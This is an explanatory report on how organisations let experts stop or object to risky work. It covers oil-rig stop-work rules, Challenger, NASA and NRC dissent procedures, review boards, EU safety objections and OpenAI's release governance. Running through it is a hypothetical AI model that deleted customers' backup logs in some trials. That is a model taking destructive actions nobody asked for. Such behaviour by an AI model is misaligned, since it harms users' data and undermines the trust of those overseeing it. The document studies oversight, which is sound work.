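Many refineries, oil rigs and factories give their staff stop-work authority, which resembles the short hold the engineer would need. Workers can use it without knowing how to finish the job safely, and somebody else decides when to restart. Employers often ask workers to sign a pledge to use it. Evidence suggests that people use it readily for small problems, but much less when stopping would be expensive.

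### The US offshore rule

In 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers in the Gulf of Mexico. Three years later the US government required offshore oil and gas operators to have a stop-work procedure. Under the current rule, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*), the operator's employees and contractors all have the "responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work or decline a task when there is an imminent danger. An imminent danger is any condition, activity or practice that could reasonably lead to death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

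Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately, whether or not they agree with it. The person in charge of the job makes sure it stops in an orderly way, since abandoning a half-finished task on a rig can be dangerous. One person on each facility holds "ultimate work authority", and the operator must ensure that everyone knows who that is. Work can resume when that person determines that the danger has passed or never existed.

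Under the offshore rule, the holder of ultimate work authority must record a decision to restart work in writing, but workers do not have to give written reasons for stopping it. This suits an emergency, when nobody has time to write. In ISO and IEC votes on standards, it is the objectors who must give written reasons.

Its weakness is that the operator chooses that person, so the power to override stays inside a company that loses money while the rig is idle. A worker who thinks the job has restarted too soon can report it to the regulator, but the stop-work rule contains no appeal. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, has recommended letting workers call in the regulator when a dispute stays unresolved, according to *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018), the National Academies' record of a workshop on offshore safety. The word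 "imminent" also leaves out dangers that build up slowly, such as a pipe thinning for years.

### The right to refuse dangerous work

A legal right to refuse dangerous work is narrower than stop-work authority. It protects a worker who refuses a particular task, but it does not halt the task if the employer can find someone else to do it.

The American version was tested at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio, where maintenance workers had to step onto a wire screen about twenty feet above the floor to remove parts that had fallen from a conveyor. In June 1974 one of them fell through the screen and died. His colleagues Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell inspected the screen with their foreman and pointed out the dangerous places. Dissatisfied with the company's response, they asked the plant's safety director how to reach a federal safety official. He told them, but added that they "had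 better stop and think" about what they were doing, according to FindLaw's copy of the judgment. The next night the foreman ordered them onto the screen and they refused. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) upheld the Labor Department regulation that protected the two men. The regulation lets workers refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury and reasonably believe they have no less drastic way to avoid it. Congress's 1970 safety law does not mention such a right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981) explains that the justices unanimously let the department infer one, because Congress had meant to prevent injuries.

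Workers who use this right can lose pay for the time they refuse to work, and they cannot order anyone to repair the hazard, as the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out. If a court later decides that a refusal was unreasonable or in bad faith, the employer can also discipline or dismiss the worker.

Under Canadian federal law, which covers industries such as banking, railways and airlines, a disputed refusal to work goes through several stages. *Right to refuse dangerous work*, a guide from the public-sector union PSAC, describes the early ones. Workers with reasonable cause to believe there is a danger tell the employer that they are refusing and why. The employer investigates in their presence and gives them a written report. Workers who disagree with the report can keep refusing, and the employer must then bring in the workplace's health and safety committee or representative for a second investigation.

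If both investigations fail to settle the dispute, the labour minister's officials rule on whether there is a danger, and either side can appeal the ruling, under the procedure in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Right to refuse dangerous work*. Workers who lose the ruling must return to the task even if they appeal. Until the officials rule, the employer can give the job to another worker if it tells the replacement about the refusal and the reasons for it, according to *Health and Safety Legislation in Canada* from CCOHS, the federal workplace safety centre.

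Officials seem to reject most of the refusals that reach them. In 2013, Canada's labour minister, Kellie Leitch, said that more than 80 per cent of refusals over the previous ten years had turned out to involve no danger. She was arguing for her government's narrower legal definition of danger, which would limit the right to refuse. Her figure also doesn't show how often refusals succeed overall, because a case never reaches an official if the employer agrees that a machine is dangerous and fixes it.

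### The andon cord

Toyota made stopping the line less confrontational. Assembly workers who notice a problem, such as a bolt that will not tighten, pull a cord that runs beside the line. A lamp on an overhead board (the *andon*, named after a Japanese lantern) shows which workstation needs help, and a team leader comes to look while the line keeps moving. If they solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point at the end of the workstation, the team leader cancels the call. Otherwise, the line stops when the car reaches that point.

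A false alarm at Toyota usually takes only a minute of a team leader's time, so workers can pull the cord when they are only slightly worried. They also do not have to decide alone that the whole line should stop. But the call cannot be ignored, because the line stops automatically unless somebody deals with the problem. A company could treat the engineer's discovery the same way by sending a colleague to examine the three bad trials while launch preparations continued, and cancelling the nine o'clock release if nobody had explained them by then.

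### The leak at Richmond

Chevron had a stop-work policy that covered every individual at its refineries. On 6 August 2012, workers at its refinery in Richmond, California, had about two hours to use it while a pipe carrying flammable liquid at close to 640°F (about 340°C) was leaking. Staff soon found that they could not isolate the pipe from the rest of the unit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) concluded that shutting down the unit at that point could have prevented what followed.

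Instead, staff reduced the flow and began stripping insulation off the pipe to find the leak, hoping to clamp it. Some of them were uneasy and some recommended a shutdown, but nobody formally used their authority to stop the job. One employee gave an opinion and then "walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions". Another suggested stopping to think again. A manager replied that this was an emergency, and the employee dropped the subject because they didn't want to "take any flack for stopping the job myself".

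The work continued after a flash fire broke out. A firefighter's pole may have punctured the pipe, which had corroded until it was too thin to hold the liquid. The pipe burst, and a cloud of vapour engulfed the crew and caught fire. The fire endangered 19 workers, and more than 15,000 residents sought medical attention, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015).

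Staff had objected to the pipe long before it leaked. In 2002 an inspector found corrosion in the section that later burst, and recommended upgrading the pipe during the next major maintenance shutdown, in 2007. The planning team rejected the upgrade because the measurements in its database showed plenty of metal left. But those measurements came from fittings that corroded more slowly, and the database didn't include the inspector's finding because company guidelines had it recorded in a set of notes instead. Before the 2011 shutdown, specialists recommended replacing the pipe, and the team refused again.

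The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the planning process rejected requests that lacked hard data from the refinery's own equipment, even requests for inspections to collect that data. The engineer would face the same problem if the company had to know why the model had deleted the logs before it would agree to hold the release, since the purpose of the hold is to find out.

Chevron had some warning that staff might not use their authority to stop work. In a 2008 survey of 389 operators and mechanics at Richmond, 95 per cent said people ought to stop unsafe work by anyone at any time, but only 68 per cent said they did so. By 2010, the share of operators and mechanics who thought stopping a job could get them in trouble had risen from 7 to 12 per cent, and the share of managers and engineers willing to stop anyone at any time had fallen from 77 to 64 per cent.

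People may also describe themselves too favourably in surveys. The board cites a 2010 study by the RAD Group, a consultancy, in which 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, stepped in on only 39 per cent of the unsafe acts they saw.

### Why people leave the authority unused

Richmond's workers did stop jobs when a colleague lacked protective equipment, skipped a step in a procedure or was working in dangerous weather. Those stops cost little and seldom contradicted a manager. Stopping work because of a leak, however, meant shutting down a unit against the wishes of more senior people standing beside the pipe. When everybody has the authority to stop work, each person can assume that someone better placed will use it. The employee who walked away from the leak made that assumption.

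Doubt makes this worse, because people with little information can easily persuade themselves that their unease is mistaken. Some firefighters at Richmond believed that the liquid was at about 130°F, and nobody on the scene knew how thin the pipe had become. The RAD Group's workers said they kept quiet because they expected the other person to become angry or defensive, and because they did not think they could get the work to stop.

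Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry for *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018). They concluded that whether workers stop depends on their surroundings as well as their willingness. Fear of other people's reactions, disagreement about the risk and worries about credibility made stopping harder, while support from managers and teammates made it easier. A written policy also helped, because workers could point to it as their reason. The researchers did not check these findings against workers' behaviour, and one of them, David Provan, later said that the team never observed a decision to stop.

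Managers can undermine a stop-work policy by how they treat workers who use it. H2Tools (2025), a site that collects safety lessons, describes a plant where operators knew from their training that they could start an emergency shutdown without anyone's approval. Management failed to support this authority, and the plant's investigations undermined it. An explosion injured workers and damaged property. In *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017), a master's thesis based on six interviews, workers in western Canada said that formal stops brought bureaucracy and a possible reprimand. They found it more effective to tell a colleague about a danger. Six interviews can illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is.

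According to the National Academies, only 46.3 per cent of participants in a safety review on the Deepwater Horizon shortly before the blowout felt they could report a risky situation they had caused without fear of reprisal. One participant had seen people lose their jobs after a colleague filled in a bad observation card about them. Workers who expect blame for reporting their own mistakes may well expect it for stopping somebody else's job too, although the two acts are different.

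A stop-work policy can even expose workers to more blame after an accident. In 1999 a fire killed four people at the Tosco refinery, also in California, during work to replace a pipe. Managers said afterwards that the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board responded that planning the job properly would have been a better safeguard. Stopping a job already under way leaves contractors and equipment idle, which costs money, and a worker may have to defy a supervisor's direct instructions to do it.

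### When stopping is routine

People stop work far more often when stopping does not feel like defiance. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports on three months of fieldwork at a water company, including shifts with six repair crews. On more than half of the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew, often because it had better tools or more people. They did not think of these as safety decisions, although the extra people or better tools often made the work safer.

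The company's schedulers expected crews to hand jobs back, and the crews did not have to convince anyone they were right. Operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because they were tired and had not suffered for it. They were more reluctant to stop when customers had no water, when they would have to leave a hole in the road, or when no other crew was free.

Formal checklists had little effect. All but one of the crews said that at least one item on that day's checklists was impossible to follow, but they did the work anyway because the next crew would have had the same problem. The researchers saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once, when an operator realised that a repair lay inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer. The operator already knew the rule and had not opened the checklist.

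Havinga and colleagues counted a job as stopped whenever a crew did not finish it at the planned time with the usual people. That definition is very broad, since it includes handing over a leaking water meter, which has little in common with shutting down a refinery. In *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, Havinga accepts that some decisions are difficult but expects that companies could avoid many of them by organising work differently. For the engineer, that would mean having a team whose normal job was to take over a model with an unexplained fault. Reporting the deleted logs would then be more like passing on a repair than accusing the launch manager of recklessness.

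After the fire, Chevron set rules in advance for when a leak must lead to a shutdown. Under the new protocol, operators, engineers and inspectors meet at a safe distance and work through questions about the leak's likely cause, the liquid's temperature and the pipe's history. The protocol also lists situations in which they must shut down the unit. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a leak like the one in 2012 would now require a shutdown. The protocol still depends on people reporting the facts honestly, but they no longer have to find the courage to overrule a manager during a leak.

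California also changed its refinery rules. The National Academies' *Current Systems for Worker Responses to Unsafe Conditions, Worker Interventions, and Reporting* (2018) describes how they divide the power to stop work. Any employee can refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious harm, and can recommend shutting down a process. The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to shut it down. Employees can also report hazards anonymously, and the company must answer written reports within 30 days. Giving a specific person the authority to shut down makes it harder for everyone to wait for someone else to act, though it puts a great deal of pressure on that person.

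### Accidents and misuse

Researchers have yet to show that giving workers the authority to stop unsafe work reduces accidents. Havinga and colleagues say that attempts to encourage workers to stop have had limited success. They also discuss the training airlines developed to help crews speak up to their captains. Some courses made people more willing to challenge a superior in training exercises, but Havinga and colleagues say the training as a whole has not been found to improve safety.

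Offshore death rates do not settle the question either. Joseph Leimkuhler, a drilling executive, told the National Academies workshop that deaths per working rig in the Gulf of Mexico had stayed flat since the early 1980s, at about 1.5 a year for every 50 rigs. That gives no sign that the 2013 rule saved lives, but with only one or two deaths expected each year, a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Richmond is better evidence that stopping work in time can prevent a disaster, but it is equally good evidence that a stop-work policy may not get the work stopped in time.

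Nobody seems to have counted how often workers misuse these powers, but lawmakers have worried about it. Before passing the 1970 safety law, Congress dropped a proposal that would have let workers leave some dangerous jobs without losing wages, which critics called "strike with pay". In Canada, an employer can discipline a worker for abusing the right to refuse, but only after all investigations and appeals have finished, according to CCOHS. Officials reject a high share of Canadian refusals, but this does not measure abuse, because a worker can have reasonable cause to fear a danger and still be wrong.

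The surveys suggest that workers stop work too rarely rather than too often. But the people surveyed often face the danger themselves, and may lose pay or annoy their workmates by stopping. An engineer who delays a model's release faces no physical danger from the model and stays on salary during the delay, so the restraint of oil rig workers is only weak evidence that office staff would use the same power as sparingly.

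## What happens when experts object to a launch, a study or a product?

In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the launch of Challenger. They also worked in offices and faced no danger themselves, since they were in Utah and the launch pad was in Florida. Their objection failed, and all seven astronauts on board died. NASA and the US nuclear regulator now require managers to answer an expert's objection, though managers can still go ahead. In medical research, and under the European Union's rules on food and medicines, some safety objections do block an action, at least for a time.

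### The night before Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against hot gas. Since 1982 NASA had listed the rings as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a seal was damaged on a 1985 flight, NASA imposed a "launch constraint", which should have held later flights until somebody dealt with the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, waived it six times in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

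On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. After the coldest launch so far, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had found jet-black grease where gas had leaked past a seal. He thought cold rubber would be too stiff to close the gap in time. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F.

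NASA's managers made the serious point that a launch at 75°F had leaked too. Boisjoly answered that the cold launch had leaked much more, but he could not quantify the danger when asked. He had been trying to get the data since October. He could say only that the forecast temperature was "away from goodness" in the data he had. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that it might ground the shuttle until April.

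George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, which it could have used simply by repeating its recommendation.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, the company said the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The next morning a booster joint failed, and the shuttle broke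 up 73 seconds after lift-off.

Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol was used to convincing NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night it was trying to convince NASA that it was not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that no such proof was possible, because even on Challenger five of the joints had held. The engineer with three bad trials in forty likewise can't prove that the model will delete a given customer's logs, because most of the time it doesn't.

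The objection also stopped too low in the hierarchy, because Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, chose not to pass it up the launch chain. At about 11.30 that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, an official higher up the chain, and warned him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that matter settled at his own level. The presidential commission thought NASA would have been highly unlikely to launch if the people deciding had known all the facts.

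### NASA's formal dissent

NASA's present procedure was shaped more by the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), the accident's investigators asked for engineers independent of the programme's budget and schedule. NASA responded by giving its engineering, safety and medical specialists "technical authority", with funding and reporting lines separate from those of the projects they check. These specialists also guide objectors through the dissent process.

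Under NASA's *NID 7120.148*, a set of rules for space flight projects, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or raise a formal dissent. If there is time, the dissenter and the other side write a joint memo setting out the facts they agree on, the two positions with their likely consequences, and what each side recommends. The memo goes to the next level of management, and managers one level higher must also be told about it. In an emergency, the two sides can make their case orally and write it up later. Management's decision goes into the project's records, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

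These rules would have made it much harder for Reinartz to keep the dispute at his own level. But they don't pause a launch during an appeal or set a deadline for an answer, so someone who dissents the night before a launch still needs a manager willing to stop the countdown.

NASA also expects a dissenter to bring a well-supported argument based on data. An older set of NASA slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, distinguished a "sound rationale" from "unyielding opposition". Boisjoly had the rationale but not enough data, which was partly why he wanted to wait.

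Managers might fear that staff would use such a procedure to hold up projects. Hyde and colleagues warn that even the threat of a formal dissent can delay decisions, but they say it is more common for people to go on disagreeing about a risk after a project has accepted it, without anyone filing a dissent that would settle the matter.

A reorganisation in 2026 may have weakened the appeal route. ExecutiveGov reported that NASA's associate administrator would also serve as its chief engineer. Engineering dissents had previously gone to those two posts in turn, so a dissenter now has one fewer person to persuade but also loses a chance of a fresh hearing.

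### Starliner

On 5 June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took off on its first crewed flight, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station for a planned visit of a week or two. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule could dock only after four recovered. NASA and Boeing spent the summer deciding whether it could safely bring the astronauts home. On 24 August NASA chose to send it back empty, and Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

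At the time, officials described the discussions as tense but healthy. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* reports that officials responded to rumours of formal dissents by saying NASA had not yet made a decision anyone could dissent from. They also said the final decision was unanimous, and the programme's manager denied that there had been "yelling screaming" meetings. NASA's outside safety panel commended the agency's handling of the mission, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*.

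An investigation that NASA published in February 2026, based on 66 interviews, gave a much worse account. *We failed them*, in The Space Review, quotes one person who told the investigators, "There was yelling in meetings." *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces a long extract. Leaders at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme seemed ready to accept the risk of bringing the crew home in Starliner. Many staff believed these leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and the result was "organizational silence". Holders of technical authority felt that managers undervalued or ignored them. Some interviewees thought that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Lund had made the same complaint in 1986.

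At the Starliner meetings, people felt pressure while they were still deciding what to say, and one interviewee remembered colleagues asking, "Why bother?" Formal dissent was little help with this, because by NASA's own account it begins only after someone has made a decision.

Still, the cautious side won this time, partly because the astronauts could live on the station until another spacecraft came for them. The investigators noted that several managers had gained their experience on the shuttle, when crews had no such refuge. The empty capsule landed safely, but a thruster on its crew module failed on the way down. If the one remaining backup had also failed, anyone aboard would have died.

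NASA has since classified the flight as its most serious type of mishap. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions, according to NASA. Members of the safety panel also became more critical, arguing in late 2025 that NASA should have declared a mishap or a close call while the capsule was still in orbit, because that would have made it clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew came home. In June 2026 NASA and Boeing were still working through the issues in the report, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

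### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, handles objections differently before and after it has taken a position. The NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* explains that an employee who helped write or review a draft document can file a "non-concurrence". Once the NRC has taken a position, any employee or contractor can file a "differing professional opinion".

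Under a directive from the NRC (2020), the senior manager above the person who signs the document decides on a non-concurrence. A differing professional opinion gets a fuller hearing under the rules in NRC (2023). A panel of employees who know the subject reviews it, and a senior official then decides and explains the decision to the objector. An objector who loses can appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The NRC aimed to finish the first stage in 135 business days, or about six months, and an appeal in 77. Managers are supposed to act sooner if an opinion seems to reveal an immediate danger, but otherwise the challenged position stays in force.

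The best-known case concerns Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector there, argued in a 2013 filing that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He wanted the reactors shut down until somebody had shown that they could withstand that shaking. The reactors kept running while his objection was considered. Reviewers disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014.

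Staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, out of thousands of decisions, according to Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of dissent channels across US government agencies by the watchdog group POGO, found few public cases in which using one had led to a change. Successes would be easy to miss, though, because a manager who fixes a draft after a non-concurrence has no reason to announce it.

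The NRC forbids reprisals against objectors, whether by managers or by colleagues. In 2018 it completed a study of reprisals and their "chilling effect" on other staff, and it later revised both procedures partly in response. It also adopted a separate policy for handling complaints of retaliation. These changes suggest that the ban alone was not enough.

In March 2026 the NRC changed both procedures to make them much faster. Congress had told it in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to keep the delay from a differing opinion in proportion to the opinion's importance for safety, and a presidential order in 2025 called for wider reform of the agency. Non-concurrences had been taking 59 business days, and the target is now 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions has fallen from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. The NRC hopes to meet these targets by having reviewers work on nothing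 else, refusing to re-examine issues it has already dealt with, and using a screening tool to give more effort to the objections that matter most for safety.

King says the reviews will be as thorough as before. The evidence so far is two trial runs, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, so they are weak evidence of whether a panel can properly examine a settled position in a month. They also measured how quickly the NRC answered, not whether it was right. The screening tool also carries a risk, because someone has to rate an objection's importance before anyone has investigated it. Chevron's planners at Richmond made a similar judgement when they turned down pipe inspection requests for lack of data.

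But slow answers fail objectors too. A careful report six months after the release would be no use to the AI engineer.

### Review boards that can refuse a study

An institutional review board is a committee that examines research on people before it starts. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on such research, covers most studies that federal agencies conduct or fund, and lets a board approve a study, require changes or reject it. Under section 46.112, officials of a university or hospital can reject a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not.

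Section 46.109 requires a board that refuses a study to give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond, in person or in writing. The board does not have to say how to fix the study. The rule provides no appeal to a higher body, so the researcher has to either revise the proposal or persuade the board to reconsider.

This power belongs to the board as a whole, which has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Approval needs a majority of the members present, so one worried member can be outvoted. A single experienced reviewer can approve some low-risk research, but only the full board can refuse a study. Under the rule, boards weigh the risks to participants but should not consider the long-term effects of applying what a study discovers, so possible misuse of the findings is not a ground for refusal.

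Boards seldom refuse a proposal. A survey for a national commission in the 1970s found that they rejected fewer than one in a hundred, but asked for changes or more information in about half. The threat of refusal probably matters more than actual refusals, since a researcher who cannot start without approval has a strong reason to accept the changes.

If a review board refuses a company's study, the company may be able to find another board. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, revealed that it had sought approval to test a fictitious gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens. Two commercial boards, which charge fees for their reviews, refused, but a third approved the study unanimously. The Food and Drug Administration had considered making researchers tell each board about earlier reviews, but dropped the idea in 2006. The GAO reported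 in 2023 that independent boards, most of them commercial, reviewed 48 per cent of research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25 per cent in 2012.

Other critics think boards are too cautious. Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that American consent requirements had slowed recruitment to a large trial of heart-attack treatments, delaying its results and causing thousands of deaths. Their figure depends on how quickly doctors would have adopted the treatments, but they are right that patients can die while a board protects a study's participants.

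### Safety objections to foods and medicines in the EU

Companies that want to sell a food new to the European Union normally need a full safety assessment. Regulation 2015/2283 offers a shorter route for traditional foods that many people in at least one country outside the EU have eaten as part of their usual diet for at least 25 years. The company notifies the European Commission, which passes the notification to the member states and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). They have four months to make a "duly reasoned" safety objection. If nobody objects, the Commission authorises the food, as it did in 2018 for fonio, a West African grain.

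A single objection from EFSA or any member state closes the shorter route, and the Commission cannot overrule it. The objector has to give scientific reasons why the food might be unsafe but does not have to prove that it is. In 2022, for example, EFSA objected to dried butterfly pea flowers, which people in South-East Asia use to make a blue tea. The flowers contain small proteins called cyclotides, some of which can damage cells, and EFSA did not think the available evidence settled whether they were safe to consume.

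The company can then file a fuller application, which must include data that answer the objection. EFSA has six months to give an opinion, though it can pause that period to ask for more information, and the Commission then has three months to propose a decision. Companies have submitted only a few dozen notifications under the shorter route since the regulation took effect in 2018, so it offers limited evidence about how a lone objector would behave under a heavier workload.

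The EU sets a stricter test for objections to medicines. A company that wants to sell a medicine in several EU countries can have one national regulator lead the assessment, which the others are expected to accept. Under Directive 2001/83, another country can refuse only if it sees a "potential serious risk to public health", and it must explain its reasons in detail. Commission guidelines describe such a risk as a significant probability that a serious hazard, such as death or lasting disability, will affect public health.

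After an objection, national regulators have 60 days to reach agreement in a coordination group, where the company can also make its case. If they fail, the dispute goes to a scientific committee of the European Medicines Agency, which has another 60 days, with a possible extension of up to 90. The Commission then makes a decision that binds every country involved, so the objecting country may have to authorise the medicine it opposed.

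These disputes are rare. Companies file roughly a thousand applications a year through the shared procedures, mostly for generic drugs. Countries object on safety grounds to a few per cent of them, settle most of those cases in the coordination group, and send only a handful a year to the agency. A country that skips the procedure may have to pay damages. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Britain, then a member, had broken EU law seriously enough to be liable when it rejected a generic antidepressant that Denmark had approved.

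### Proof, independence, delay and records

In 1986, the burden shifted to Thiokol to prove that the launch was unsafe, although no NASA rule required this. It shifted during a conversation in which NASA, a customer with a schedule to keep, expressed dismay. This could hardly happen at a review board, because a study needs a majority in favour to start, however weak the opponents' arguments are. EU rules put part of the burden on the objector, but require a reason to suspect harm rather than proof. They require more for medicines, where another country's regulator has already examined the evidence and approved the product.

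Thiokol's engineers depended on managers who were on the phone with their largest customer, NASA. NASA's technical authorities have their own funding, but the final appeal is still to the head of NASA, the agency that wants to launch. Most members of a university's review board work for the university, so they are not very independent either, but a federal rule protects their decision and the university cannot change that rule. An AI company could give its safety committee the same power on paper, but it could also take that power away unless doing so required the consent of someone outside the company.

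The binding procedures also do more to limit the harm a mistaken objection can do. A butterfly-pea importer who meets an objection loses the short approval route but can still use the long one. During a dispute over a medicine, countries that have already accepted the assessment can authorise the drug at the company's request, so their patients need not wait for the country that objected. An objection to one stage of an AI release could work in the same way. In 1986 NASA could only launch or not launch, and it had no rule for how long a "no" would last, which made it easy for Mulloy to suggest that the objection would mean waiting until April.

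Challenger's flight-readiness papers were several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem. The engineers put their case in writing, in charts that Thiokol faxed to NASA the evening before the launch, but the officials who approved the launch did not know of this written recommendation. NASA's rules now call for a joint memo presenting both positions to more senior managers. The NRC can also keep a record of dissent. For example, a staff paper to the commissioners on reactor inspections noted that someone had formally disagreed with part of it (NRC). Review boards must minute their votes, their reasons for refusing a study and a summary of any dispute, but they rarely publish any of this. EFSA publishes its objections, so the next company that wants to sell butterfly-pea tea can read exactly what it will have to disprove.

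## Who can stop a release at an AI company today?

At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, senior leaders decide whether to release a model, usually after hearing from an internal safety group. None has published a rule under which an employee's objection delays a release. At OpenAI, however, a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt a release, and its chair has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay.

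### Advice and decisions at OpenAI

Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. The framework covers severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches "High" in any category needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

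At OpenAI, staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews both. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.

The group's power is only advisory. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule protects OpenAI from the kind of prolonged debate that stopped the assisted dying bill, but it also means that the company's safety advisers cannot delay a release for more tests, even by a week, unless the executives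 agree.

Any OpenAI employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. Employees can also report a suspected breach of the framework. OpenAI promises to investigate these reports, but a report does not pause the release. The engineer whose model deleted the backup logs might not have a breach to report, because lost logs fall far short of severe harm and OpenAI could release that model without breaking its framework.

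In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The advisory group remained, but by November OpenAI was saying that this group may review safety decisions, rather than that it must review every one.

### The Safety and Security Committee

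In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the nonprofit kept control of it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had been reviewing the plan, and OpenAI made several commitments to win their consent. According to Fortune (2025), the central commitment was that safety decisions must come before financial considerations.

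The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", under the terms listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It can do this even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds, so it does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule. The published terms give nobody at the company a way to override the committee.

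The terms also partly protect the committee's independence. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. The first chair under these terms is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance, which would make it harder to weaken the committee quietly.

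The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against the restructuring, quotes Kolter as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed a model. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

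Unlike the advisory group, the committee can apparently hold up a release by asking for more data. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter also testified about requests, and executives' agreement to a request does not show how they would respond to an order they disliked.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the resources to supervise OpenAI properly. All its members are part-time. By September 2026 the nonprofit had hired people to give away money but had not announced any staff for the committee, and it had no chief executive of its own. Apart from Kolter, every member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board, so the committee's other members helped to run the company whose releases they could halt.

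By late October 2026, OpenAI had to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Ten months into that year, it had not named one. It had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

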